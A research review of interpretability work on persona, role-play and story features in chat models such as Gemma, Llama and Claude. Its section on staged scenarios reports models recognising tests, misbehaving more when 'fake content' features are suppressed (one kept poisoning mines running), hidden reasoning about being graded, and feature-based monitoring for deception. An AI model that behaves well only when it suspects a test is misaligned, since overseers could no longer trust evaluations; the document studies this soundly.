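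The overlap figure needs a baseline, such as the similarity between two answers that the *same* persona gives on different topics. If that similarity were also about 21%, the low overlap would have little to do with personas. A stricter test would make every persona give the same answer in the same plain words. Differences in word choice then couldn't explain any features that still differed between the graphs.

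Other methods leave the same question open. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) finds a part of the network for each persona by searching for the weights that make the persona's sample responses most likely. Weights that supply only the persona's favourite words would also make those responses more likely. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain copied activations between runs to find which ones carry a persona's influence on an objective task. They found that early MLP layers enrich the model's representations of the words that describe the persona, and that attention in the middle layers uses these representations to shape the answer. If Gemma-2-2B works similarly, much of the processing that makes it take on a persona may happen well before layer 21.

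### A preschooler and the square root of 27

Tracing a single answer can show how an assigned role changes it. Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Claude replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When given no role or told that it was a graduate student, it gave the correct answer, 3√3.

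The attribution graph leads from "preschool student" to features for children of preschool age, though the prompt doesn't mention a child or an age. These lead to features for role-playing as a child, which boost "I don't know". Some of the role-playing features respond to examples of children speaking, and others to the Assistant playing a role on instruction. Amplifying one of these features to three times its strength changed Claude's answer to "How old are you?" from a statement that it is an AI to "I'm 5 years old!"

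A feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributed. It was active for the graduate student too, so it doesn't produce "I don't know" by itself. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answered, and amplifying it there made the preschooler more likely to refuse. Refusal therefore depends on both the role and the difficulty of the question.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to the grid's cell (b), where the model plays a character in plain style. "I don't know" is a first-person claim that is true of the character but false of the model, which can give the answer when it isn't assigned this role. The graph explains why Claude produced the sentence but doesn't identify a feature that marks it as pretence.

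The feature for the Assistant playing a role is a better candidate for a frame marker than anything SRPS found, because its examples involve role-play rather than one subject. A good first test would be to check whether it fires for the graduate student role, which leads to the same answer as the default. Kauvar presents the work as a preliminary look at one prompt.

### Two answers to the same prompt

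Comparing prompts with and without a role has the drawback that the prompts contain different words. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoided this by keeping the prompt fixed and comparing two answers to it, one showing an unwanted behaviour and one not. For each answer, they estimated how much a feature's activity on the prompt contributed:

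$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here a is the activation on a token of the prompt and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient, g, measures how a small change in a affects the loss, which is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability.

Suppose a feature's reading, $a \cdot d_i$, is 3 on this prompt and 1 on average. If each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.5, δ for the bad answer is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If each extra unit lowers the loss on the good answer by 0.1, δ for the good answer is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Both answers share the same prompt and therefore the same reading, so the difference of 0.8 comes entirely from how much each answer depends on the feature.

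The researchers applied this to 35 pairs of answers from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and become broadly malicious, and to 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, they found more features that could steer the behaviour among those with the largest differences in attribution than among those with the largest differences in activation. This supports the earlier finding that how much a feature's activation rises during bad training is a poor guide to its effect.

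The same feature ranked first for both models. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it made answers aggressive and inflammatory. Steering also increased malicious answers by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than with any other feature tested. A feature for a provocative tone can evidently change what a model recommends, which is another reason to control for tone when looking for role features.

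Neither case concerns role-play, but the method would suit it. A researcher could cast a model as a ship's computer, ask whether it is afraid, and compare answers that stay in character with answers that step out of it. The role instruction would be the same for both, so its vocabulary alone couldn't produce a difference.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) compares a chat model's feature activity when it answers the same questions as the assistant and as the user. The "assistant persona" feature ranked ninth among those more active in the assistant's answers. It is most active on the marker that opens an assistant message, and no other feature is as active there. Its activity also fell more than any other feature's in models trained on bad advice, and restoring it brought malicious answers below 1%.

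This feature may still represent a writing style as well as the speaker. The web texts that activate it most strongly are explanatory articles that resemble ChatGPT's usual tone. Amplifying it gave clear, practical advice, while subtracting it gave whimsical, abstract answers. In the grid, it might therefore be weaker in (f), where the Assistant speaks sincerely in literary style, than in (a), where it speaks plainly, whereas a commitment marker should be equally active in both.

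### Staged scenarios and fictional ones

Developers often test a chat model by inventing a situation in which it could misbehave, such as an office where it could delete evidence unnoticed. These scenarios are made up but not presented as stories. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of that model, describes features that respond to such scenarios.

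Anthropic compared an early post-training version of the model with the final one and ranked features by how much they rose on four tests for misbehaviour. The feature "fake or suspicious content", which fires on false statements and fabricated terms and promotes words such as "fake" and "fraud", ranked between first and fifth on all four. A separate feature, "fictional content and entities", which promotes "fictional", reached the top ten on only one test, a set of blackmail scenarios, where it ranked seventh.

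So a "this is staged" feature doesn't seem to be the same as a fiction feature. Searle's two ways of pretending to be Nixon help explain why they might differ. A novelist is like someone playing Nixon in charades, who hides nothing, while someone who writes fake company emails to test a model is like a man posing as Nixon to get past the Secret Service. The two features promoted different words and became more active on different tests, so a developer shouldn't treat them as interchangeable, although feature splitting means they could still be fragments of one broader concept.

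Features and directions found by comparing prompts can nevertheless have similar effects. The researchers suppressed ten features one at a time, including some for fantasy, imagination and living in a simulation. They also suppressed four directions from pairs of prompts, one of which contrasted "a fictional scenario" with "a real scenario". On 100 staged prompts, the unmodified model said that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the features or directions made it say so less often, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8 or 9%. Ten random features of the same size had less effect on how often the model said it might be in a test, and caused no misbehaviour.

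In longer conversations, suppressing either the "fake" feature or the fictional-versus-real direction increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One scenario put Claude in charge of mines that were poisoning villages' water. Claude normally recognized the test and objected, "I shouldn't be roleplaying as an autonomous AI system". With the "fake" feature suppressed, it accepted the role and kept production going.

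Anthropic describes this as steering the model towards seeing its situation as real. This explanation is slightly odd, because a model that believed the poisoning was real would have more reason to stop. The researchers suggest that recognizing a test may remind Claude of its principles. The feature could also represent a general suspicion that makes the model careful, which would fit the words it promotes. The features predicted misbehaviour only weakly in ordinary runs of an earlier version.

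These features describe the situation, but a commitment marker would have to describe the speaker. When Claude recognizes that an office is staged and says it won't delete the evidence, the office is pretend but the refusal is the Assistant's own. An active "fake" feature is therefore not evidence that the model's "I" belongs to a character. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic's emotion vectors may track features of a situation, such as how few options remain, and only appear to track emotions.

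Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes monitoring training with features for concepts such as deception and distress. The company flagged the conversations where these features were most active, but some were false alarms, in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing a story whose character invoked it. The features alone didn't separate the model's own behaviour from a character's, so Anthropic had another Claude model sort the conversations into groups to remove the false alarms.

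Some features in the same study look like reversed commitment markers. When Mythos Preview answered a question about its circumstances, a feature for acting and hypocrisy was active as the model described being "fully present". Features for fake smiles and hidden struggle were active as it wrote about not wanting to perform emotions it didn't feel. But the answer was about performing, and Anthropic says the features may reflect only that subject. A better test would use an answer that never mentions acting or hiding.

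A model can represent even a plain question about itself as staged. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos Preview to describe individual activations in words, though these descriptions can contain invented details. During a long conversation about consciousness, the descriptions included "red-teaming/jailbreak transcript", while Claude's visible answers treated the questions as sincere. In two other cases, the descriptions suggested hidden reasoning about being graded. The researchers found no SAE feature for this, perhaps because the dictionary was too small. A comparison between cells (a) and (b) should therefore use prompts that look equally like tests. Otherwise, a feature that differs between them might reflect suspicion about the user.

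## What role-play shares with the Assistant and stories do not

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the features active in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google DeepMind chat model, when it answers as the Assistant, plays an assigned character or writes a story. They conclude that role-play personas keep a core of features associated with the Assistant and that story characters lack it. The evidence is stronger for role-play than for stories, because the story prompts differ from the other prompts in much more than who is speaking.

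### One message, five speakers

The researchers started with 100 ordinary user messages and wrote 75 emotional versions of each, one for every combination of 25 emotions and three targets: the model, the user or someone else. In one joyful version, the user has just persuaded an airline to pay for a broken luggage handle. In another, the user's partner is thrilled about the airline.

Gemma answered all 7,500 messages as the Assistant, then again as each of four characters, which gave 30,000 role-play samples. The characters were Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; and a dog named Poppy. A short system prompt such as "You are a dog named Poppy" set the role. For the third setting, Gemma responded to 5,000 story requests, each with an everyday concept to mention and an emotion for a character to express. The researchers used 50 tokens of each reply.

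Two-thirds of the role-play messages repeat an Assistant message word for word, so only the system prompt differs. The rest are the messages aimed at the model, which were reworded to suit each character, for example by thanking the dog for wagging its tail. The story requests have no counterparts in the Assistant or role-play setting.

In the grid of six settings, the stories belong in cell (e). Most of the role-play is closer to (c) than to (b), because the replies often open with stage directions, such as the robot's whirring sounds. The Assistant samples only roughly match (a), because they mostly contain sympathy and advice rather than the Assistant's claims about itself.

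### From thousands of features to a few hundred

Danilov and colleagues used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of about 65,000 features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34. They read the features at two groups of tokens. One group is the five tokens between the user's message and the reply, which include the markers that end one turn and open the next. The other is every "you" in the user's message and every "I" in the reply.

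The tokens just before a reply are a sensible place to look for features that represent the speaker. In Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings on the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with only 0.59 for readings on the punctuation that ends the user's message.

Three filters then removed most of the features:

1. **Frequency.** A feature had to be active in at least 40% of samples at one of the tokens between turns, or 60% at "you" or "I", which can occur several times in a sample. The thresholds evidently apply within a setting or persona, since some surviving features fire only in stories.
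2. **Unevenness.** The researchers dropped any feature that was active about equally often for the Assistant, the four personas and the stories.
3. **Wording.** They changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as", and reworded the story request. A feature between turns had to stay active in at least 40% of samples under each version.

The wording filter removes a feature that detects only the phrase "You are", but not one that detects the word "dog", because "dog" is still there in "Respond as a dog named Poppy".

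The researchers next steered with each remaining feature on 12 new prompts: four questions to the Assistant about its identity, four roles and four story requests. They added and subtracted the feature's direction at twice its peak activation and took three samples each time, which gave 72 texts per feature. A language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared these with 36 unsteered texts, described the most consistent change and listed the texts that showed it. A feature passed if the change appeared in at least 10 of the 12 texts for at least two of the six combinations of setting and steering direction. After this test, 108, 225 and 196 features remained in the three layers, out of the 11,755, 31,357 and 26,364 that were active at the chosen tokens.

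The judge found 98% of the effects a human reader found, and the reader also saw 90% of the effects the judge reported. But its instructions described a feature as doing one coherent thing, which may have encouraged it to see consistency. To check for such problems, the researchers gave it texts steered with 50 random directions per layer. Between 20 and 36 passed at each layer, so passing the steering test means little by itself.

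The kind of effect is more informative. The researchers found no clear common effect for 69 to 85% of the random directions that passed, compared with 21 to 26% of the real features. No random direction brought out the Assistant. This is useful evidence at layer 9, where about 2.7 would have done so at the real features' rate. At each later layer the expected number is below one, so finding none is unsurprising.

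### What the surviving features do

Danilov and colleagues sorted the features by the effect of steering rather than by the texts that activate them. Four classes are most relevant here, and the others mainly concern grammar, layout and leftover emotion.

| Class | Effect of steering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | more vivid and poetic text | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | a manner of speaking, such as formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
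| Concept | a subject, such as teaching or machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | the Assistant's habits, identity or commentary | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Tone and Concept features give each persona its character. At layer 17, the janitor has a feature for "gritty" speech, the teacher has one for friendliness, and the dog has one for sounding childlike. At least 94% of the Tone features also changed the Assistant's answers when the researchers steered with them, so Tone features behave like register detectors.

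The 15 Assistant-inducing features are of three kinds. Four are **Assistant-summoning** features, all at layer 9. When they are amplified, the model stops speaking as a character and talks about the character as the Assistant. With one amplified, a model meant to play Lyra, an elven archivist, instead offered to examine "the true nature of Lyra's personality". Three of the four also worked after the character had already spoken, so they do more than garble the instruction that sets up the role. But these features aren't especially active when the Assistant answers normally. The one in the Lyra example fires in every story sample and in no others.

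Six **Assistant-trait** features give a character one of the Assistant's habits without changing who the character is. For example, Lyra remained an archivist but kept asking whether the user had any questions. Five **Assistant-nature** features change what the speaker is. With the feature for being Gemma amplified, Lyra became "an assistant within the Library of Ascendency", which had been "trained on the knowledge of countless entities".

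### Which Assistant features stay on in a role

The next table gives the percentage of samples in which each trait or nature feature was active. Two features have no figure for stories because they were measured on the word "you" in the user's message.

| Layer | Effect of amplifying the feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | being an AI or language model | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
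| 9 | being an AI, with the Assistant's sense of "you" and "I" | 73.3 | 13.8 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 16.8 | 0.3 |
| 9 | being an overeager assistant | 82.5 | 7.0 | 16.8 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| 9 | asking whether it can help | 52.9 | 66.8 | 49.7 | 24.2 | 5.7 | – |
| 17 | being a language model, in vivid terms | 74.0 | 3.6 | 17.4 | 71.3 | 44.0 | – |
| 17 | comforting and validating the user | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
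| 17 | mentioning a response to a request | 96.4 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 98.1 | 45.9 | 1.8 |
| 17 | asking for questions | 85.1 | 89.9 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| 17 | reassuring the user that it is there to help | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| 22 | being Gemma, made by Google | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| 22 | mentioning a task or processing | 71.2 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 90.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

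The feature in the first row, which can make a character describe itself as artificial, is active in 47 to 98.9% of the role-play samples, depending on the persona. The robot is weak evidence that the Assistant persists, because a robot is artificial within its role too. But the feature is also active in about three-quarters of the samples for the janitor and the teacher, who are human. The chat format may contribute, since the word "model" precedes every reply. The same word precedes the stories, but the feature is active in only 21% of them, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

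"Active" here means only that the feature's activation is above zero. In the dog's samples, the same feature's average activation is less than a fifth of its average for the Assistant. By layer 22, the feature for being Gemma is active in 68% of the robot's samples but only 11 to 28% of the other personas'.

Even so, Gemma keeps features linked to its default speaker active while playing a role. Most of these features fire for at least one persona too, so a monitor can't use them to tell whether the model is speaking as itself. The overeager-assistant feature comes closest to separating the Assistant from the personas. It is active in 82.5% of the Assistant's samples, at most 16.8% of any persona's and 2.2% of the stories, so it might distinguish (a) from (b), (c) and (e). Danilov and colleagues did not test it on the Assistant quoting someone, as in (d), or speaking sincerely in literary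 style, as in (f). It could also be a feature for eagerness, which would not fire when the Assistant answers coolly.

The features for being an AI or having a task respond to more than the Assistant's usual tone. They are far more active for the robot than for the teacher, even though the teacher's style is closer to the Assistant's. At layer 22, the Assistant shares Tone and Concept features with the teacher about twice as often as chance would produce, and with the robot only about a third as often as chance. Some of these AI and task features may respond to machines in general.

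### The same contrast in Llama

To compare whole settings, the researchers counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half its average in the setting where it was strongest. They left out features measured on "you". They repeated the study on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a separately trained dictionary of about 131,000 features. The table gives the number of features shared at the early, middle and late layers.

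| Shared features | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role-play | 30 / 44 / 24 | 45 / 27 / 34 |
| Assistant and stories | 1 / 7 / 4 | 0 / 2 / 4 |

In Gemma, role-play and stories shared 7, 14 and 7 features. These include some of the features the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode, which are rarely active when the Assistant speaks normally.

The nine trait and nature features found in Llama were active in 74% of Assistant samples on average, 56% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of stories. The number of features shared by the Assistant and all four personas fell with depth, from 24 to 20 to 9 in Gemma and from 45 to 17 to 10 in Llama.

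The replication shows that the contrast doesn't depend on one model or one dictionary. It can't rule out an effect of the prompts or the filters, because it used the same ones.

### How the second filter widens the gap

The filter for unevenness makes it hard for certain features to appear in stories at all. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. For each feature, let $p_c$ be its density in category c, divided by the sum of its densities in all six categories (the Assistant, four personas and stories). The entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1, is

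$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{c=1}^{6} p_c \ln p_c$$

The researchers dropped every feature with H above 0.95. This filter removes a feature that fires on all samples in every category, since its H is 1. It keeps a feature that fires on all Assistant and role-play samples but on no stories, since its H is ln 5 / ln 6, or about 0.90. If that second feature also fired on 20% of the stories, its H would be about 0.955 and the filter would remove it.

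A feature that is always on for the Assistant and the personas can therefore appear in the results only if it is rare in stories. This applies to the comforting feature. The layer-9 feature for being an AI, the only one in the table with much activity in stories, has H = 0.949. If it had fired on slightly more stories, it would not have appeared in the results.

The filter makes sense for finding features that distinguish speakers, but it makes the counts of shared features hard to interpret, because the small overlap between the Assistant and stories leaves out any features common to all the settings.

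But it doesn't explain every zero. The layer-17 feature for reassuring the user varies so much between personas that it could have fired on every story and still passed. It fired on 0.1% of them, so something about the stories must keep it off.

### Nobody in the story prompts needs comforting

Role-play and the Assistant setting may share a task that stories lack. In both, a user who is upset, angry or delighted is talking to the model, which has to reply to that person. In a story, the emotion belongs to a character who doesn't exist yet, and the user has only asked for fiction. A feature for comforting the user is therefore no use there, whoever is speaking. Danilov and colleagues accept part of this when they explain that the Assistant is silent in a story, so its traits don't need expressing.

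Work on Claude supports this explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it eight messages in which the user's mood didn't match the expected reply, including complaints about a useless answer and a boring sales report. For all eight, activation of the "loving" vector rose between the end of the message and the last token before the reply. They suggest the model prepares a caring response whatever the user feels. Features read at that point may reflect the kind of reply the model is about to give as much as who is giving it.

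The position of the tokens is also a problem, because no story character has appeared between turns and most of the readings are therefore taken when the model is about to narrate. The word "I" could reveal a character, but 50 tokens are often only enough for an opening description. Gemma's response to a steering-test prompt about the last robot on a space station begins with rain and refers to the robot as "he".

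About 60% of the features found only in stories were no longer active often enough to count when Gemma continued an existing opening without being asked for a story. The researchers conclude that these features start story-writing. Because they respond to a request, they provide little evidence about what a story character is.

Steering gives better evidence for the researchers' view because it doesn't depend on a feature activating on its own. In Gemma, steering five of the six trait features and all three early nature features changed personas but not story characters. In Llama, none of the nine features changed story characters. When steering did affect a story, the Assistant appeared as a separate speaker or addressed the user while writing.

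A simpler reading of the Llama result is that these features belong to whoever is talking to the user. In role-play that is the character, while in a story it is the author, since the characters talk only to each other. This would explain why personas have the features and story characters don't, without assuming a lasting Assistant underneath the persona.

The shared features could reflect agreement between the personas and the Assistant, since all four characters in the examples that Danilov and colleagues give respond helpfully or kindly, as the Assistant would. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *ANIMASK* how common such agreement is. They had six models play characters in 40 simulated stories, then removed the character's personality at each of 3,846 decisions to see what the model did by default. On three choices in four, the persona would have accepted the default. A persona who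 despises the user would therefore be a better test. In *ANIMASK*, the default held back on one choice in six where the persona would have pressed on, and such cases would show whether Assistant features stay active when a role calls for different behaviour.

### A fairer comparison

The researchers acknowledge that their data are synthetic, in English and centred on emotion, that the replies are short, and that they used only four personas. They deliberately chose different characters for role-play and stories so that features tied to a shared character, such as one for dogs, wouldn't inflate the overlap. But this means that the character changes along with the format. One could instead keep the same upset user and janitor in both, and ask either for the janitor's reply or for a story in which he gives it.

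Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, compared behaviour in this way. In one scene, a game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror, and a companion asks what they said. The model writes the character's answer either as the character or as the scene's author. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang gave each scene a twin with a different secret, then took the rate at which answers named the scene's own secret and subtracted the rate at which they named the twin's.

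Across 11 open-weight models, when the character couldn't understand the speech, the difference was 82 percentage points in role-play and 76 when the model wrote the character's line as an author. When the character couldn't hear the speech, the differences were 87 and 81 points. So the models made much the same mistake in both roles. The study didn't examine the models' internals, but comparing the Assistant features between role-play and authorship would be a much cleaner test than comparing a reply to an upset user with the opening of a story.

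Training experiments also count against a complete split between the Assistant and story characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories in which two types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones, react differently to the same trigger. The Assistant picked up behaviour mainly from the characters most like itself. When a system prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more. This requires the model to represent something that the speaker and the story character have in common. A feature active in all three settings could represent it, and the entropy filter removes features of this kind.

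## Features that switch on for immersed speech

The other main finding of Danilov and colleagues is that suppressing certain features changes how a character speaks. When Gemma plays Lyra, the elven archivist, it normally writes stage directions about her spectacles and velvet robe and then greets the user in her voice. With the features suppressed, it says "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra" and sounds much like the Assistant. The researchers call the state behind the first kind of reply Immersive Simulation Mode and link it to two features in Gemma and one in Llama. These features are frame markers if they respond to the role, or register detectors if they respond to the stage directions and ornate prose.

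### Suppressing story features brings the Assistant back

The idea came from steering tests on Narrative features, which make text more vivid and poetic when amplified. Subtracting 11 of these features (6 of 27 at layer 9, 3 of 35 at layer 17 and 2 of 30 at layer 22) made the text less poetic and also either brought back the Assistant's manner or made the Assistant comment on the story it was supposed to be telling. On average, stories account for 76% of these 11 features' activation and role-play for 19%. Conversely, subtracting four of the 15 Assistant-inducing features made the text more literary.

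The Assistant's manner may simply be what is left when a chat model's reply loses its literary style, rather than one end of a single control in Gemma with an immersed character at the other. Danilov and colleagues come close to this view. They found no feature that supplies only the Assistant's way of talking, and suggest that this manner comes from the absence of the immersive features.

### The Assistant Axis

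The method for measuring how far a feature moves Gemma away from the Assistant is adapted from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each role. They averaged the activations over each role's responses and found the direction along which the roles differ most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant almost at the consultant end.

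The axis itself is a difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as the Assistant, and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles it plays fully. A model's position on the axis therefore measures how Assistant-like its current state is.

Danilov and colleagues built a smaller-scale version of the direction for Gemma, pointing the opposite way, from 40 neutral prompts that Gemma answered both as the Assistant and in a role. They then added and subtracted each feature while Gemma answered other prompts in a role, and measured how far Gemma's activations in later layers moved along the direction.

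A feature that already points partly along the axis will push the model along it. The researchers estimated this effect from 40 random features. Suppose random features with the same overlap as the tested feature typically separate the added and subtracted runs by 2 units, and the tested feature separates them by 5. The extra 3 units are the feature's own contribution. If random features typically differ from their expected value by 1.5 units, the score is 3/1.5 = 2.

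Each of the 11 features scored between 1.0 and 3.7 at its best layer. The lower scores are not very impressive, since about one in six random features would reach 1.0 at a given layer if their scores followed a bell curve. The very small reported p-values show only that a feature's effect was consistent across prompts, which could also be true of a random feature. One layer-9 feature moved Gemma in the opposite direction until layer 21.

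A more serious problem is that the random features don't control for literary style. Gemma's replies in a role often contain stage directions, so the average difference between role-play and ordinary answers includes a difference in style. Any feature that makes prose more literary might therefore move the model in the direction of that average difference. The other 21 Narrative features at layer 9 would be a better control, because they make text more poetic but subtracting them doesn't bring back the Assistant.

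Experiments on the original axis show the same mixture of identity and style. When told it was an economist, Qwen said Alibaba had developed it, but when Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. In its summary of the work, Anthropic suggests that this style may be the extreme of "average role-playing".

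One case study is good evidence that the axis reflects more than whether a role is in force. A user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, then asked it questions. Qwen moved away from the Assistant when a question called for an invented backstory, and back towards it when one called for an explanation. It eventually returned to the Assistant's normal range, although the instruction was still in the conversation. With activation capping, which stops a model's position from falling below a chosen level on the axis, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

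The axis also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.785 between the axes for 29 languages, where 1 would mean identical directions. The Chinese axis averaged only 0.509 with the others. Danilov and colleagues used only English, so the features they found may not have the same effect in other languages.

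### Three features in four settings

Among the 11 features, two at layer 9 separated ordinary answers from role-play and stories especially well. The researchers found a similar feature at layer 15 of Llama. The next table gives the percentage of samples in which each feature fires on at least one token. The last column covers samples in which the model continued the opening of a story without being explicitly asked for a story. Each feature's number is only its position in the dictionary.

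| Feature | Default Assistant | English teacher | Requested story | Continued story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4360 | 7.7 | 98.3 | 100 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 133 | 4.3 | 45 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 101460 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | 85.8 |

The teacher column is the most useful for separating register from frame. Of Gemma's roles, Jane the English teacher is the closest in style to the Assistant, so she comes closest to cell (b) of the grid, a role in plain style. A frame marker should fire as reliably for her as for the dog, while a register detector should often not fire for her.

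**Gemma 133** behaves more like a register detector. It fires in under half of the teacher's samples but in at least 97.5% of those for each of the other three characters. Its average peak is much lower for the teacher, at 91 compared with 341 for the janitor. Within replies, it stays active over whole stretches of character speech, covering 21 to 43% of the tokens. It also stays on in a continued story, where the prose is still literary although nobody has asked for it. Danilov and colleagues don't report whether the teacher's replies that activate the feature are the more theatrical ones, which would be a simple check.

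The steering examples fit the same explanation. Amplifying feature 133 turned Gemma's introduction of itself into fragments of literary prose, including "I felt a pang". It also replaced Lyra's first-person speech with a narrator's description of her, in lines such as "Her fingers traced a silver filigree". If the feature were for speaking *as* a character, one would expect amplifying it to produce more of Lyra's own voice. Suppressing the feature left Lyra as the archivist and removed the ornate style. This is a move from (c), a role in literary style, to (b) in the grid, as expected from suppressing a register feature. The researchers describe the result as the Assistant trying to portray a character, but it could equally be a character who speaks plainly.

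**Gemma 4360** seems to respond to the request that opens a role or story. It fires on only 1 to 3% of tokens, mainly at a line break just before the reply. It is nearly always active for the teacher, so it doesn't depend on flamboyant wording. But its density falls from 100% to 20.5% when Gemma continues a story without a request. A frame marker should stay active in that case, because the text is still a story.

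Amplifying feature 4360 left Gemma's self-introduction plain and accurate. In the story about the last robot on a space station, it changed the narration from "he" to "I", with the robot describing rain on "my chassis". The feature may affect who speaks, but this is a single example, and Gemma might sometimes choose a first-person narrator without amplification. Suppressing the feature removed Lyra's stage directions, but she was still an archivist who claimed to have been in the library for millennia.

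**Llama 101460** comes closest to a frame marker. It never fires in the ordinary answers, and it fires for the teacher in nearly every sample. It also fires in most continued stories, so unlike 4360 it can fire without an explicit request. But its average activation varies, from 0.35 for requested stories to 0.72 for the teacher and 1.12 for the dog.

Unlike the Assistant samples, the role-play samples begin with an instruction about who the model is. The feature might therefore respond to any statement of identity, including "You are a helpful assistant", and the wording filter would not have caught this. The researchers could test this by adding that sentence to the Assistant samples.

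Steering gives weaker support for the frame reading than the densities do. When the researchers subtracted feature 101460, Llama still introduced itself as Lyra, but in a voice more like a résumé, calling her an expert in "information management, classification, and retrieval". Perhaps other features also carry the role. Danilov and colleagues give this as one reason why ablating a single feature rarely had much effect.

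The feature fires between the user's message and the reply, before the model has written "I", which also limits what it could mark. If a model played a ship's computer and then added a sincere aside about itself, a single reading taken before the reply couldn't show where the role stopped.

### When no one has assigned a role

Densities in the Assistant column are low, but feature 133 sometimes activates in Gemma when no one has asked for a role or a story, mostly when the user is emotional. The density reached 23% for messages expressing stress and 16.2% for anger. Disgust, helplessness, fear, anxiety and relief also raised it. It was about 6% for playful messages, whether the playfulness was about the model, the user or someone else.

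Across all the emotions, the feature fired more often when the feeling concerned the user (2.6%) or the model (1.7%) than when it concerned a third person (0.8%). The ranking of the triggers is more useful than the exact rates, because these three figures average 1.7%, well below the 4.3% in the table. The researchers probably counted active replies differently in the two analyses.

Danilov and colleagues print six of these replies, only some of which are theatrical. One user called Gemma a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle an argument about a shared drive. Gemma began its reply by describing itself adjusting its "digital spectacles" and humming. When another user envied its stamina and perfect recall, Gemma's reply included a soft chuckle and called this "a bit of a performance". Suppressing feature 133 removed the theatrics from both replies.

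The examples for stress, anger and helplessness are different. A user overwhelmed by the choice of a yoga mat got the advice "take a deep breath with me", followed by practical help. Many chatbots comfort people this way, and the answer with the feature suppressed is similar. Since stress had the highest density, much of what activates the feature in ordinary answers may be warm, informal talk rather than anything resembling fiction. The feature is also weaker in the default setting, where it peaks at 68 on average when it fires, compared with 202 for the teacher and 341 for the janitor.

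Llama answered all six of these messages in the Assistant's usual manner, and its feature stayed off. To see whether this would last in longer conversations, the researchers ran a pilot with 12 emotional messages and 12 neutral ones. Another model, Qwen-3.7 Max, continued each conversation as the user for 10 turns.

On the emotional messages, Gemma's feature was active from the first turn and stayed at about 72% of its average role-play level. Llama's feature started at zero, reached its average role-play level by the fourth turn and stayed there. Both features had negligible activity in the neutral conversations. Llama's feature was also active without strange behaviour on three of the emotional prompts, where the model repeated safety refusals.

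The contrast between Gemma's immediate switch and Llama's gradual drift is hard to interpret because the experiment's setup could have produced both. The researchers chose the emotional messages because they had activated Gemma's feature, so its activity on the first turn was almost guaranteed. They also told the simulated user to keep the same mood, to go on treating the AI as if it had a body if the opening message did so, and to "deepen the immersion". Llama may have drifted because the user kept encouraging it to.

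Results from Lu and colleagues make this more likely. They simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing tasks but moved away in therapy-like talks and discussions of AI consciousness. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If Llama's feature works similarly, a late message from one of the emotional conversations should still activate it when used to open a new conversation. If the message doesn't activate it, the feature probably depends on something that builds up over the conversation.

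Models can also drift without emotional messages. In Lu and colleagues' study, requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift among 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions, although its size varied greatly between models. The drift was concentrated in behaviour sensitive to identity or register. Like the axis, this measure can reflect a change in who the model claims to be or in how it talks.

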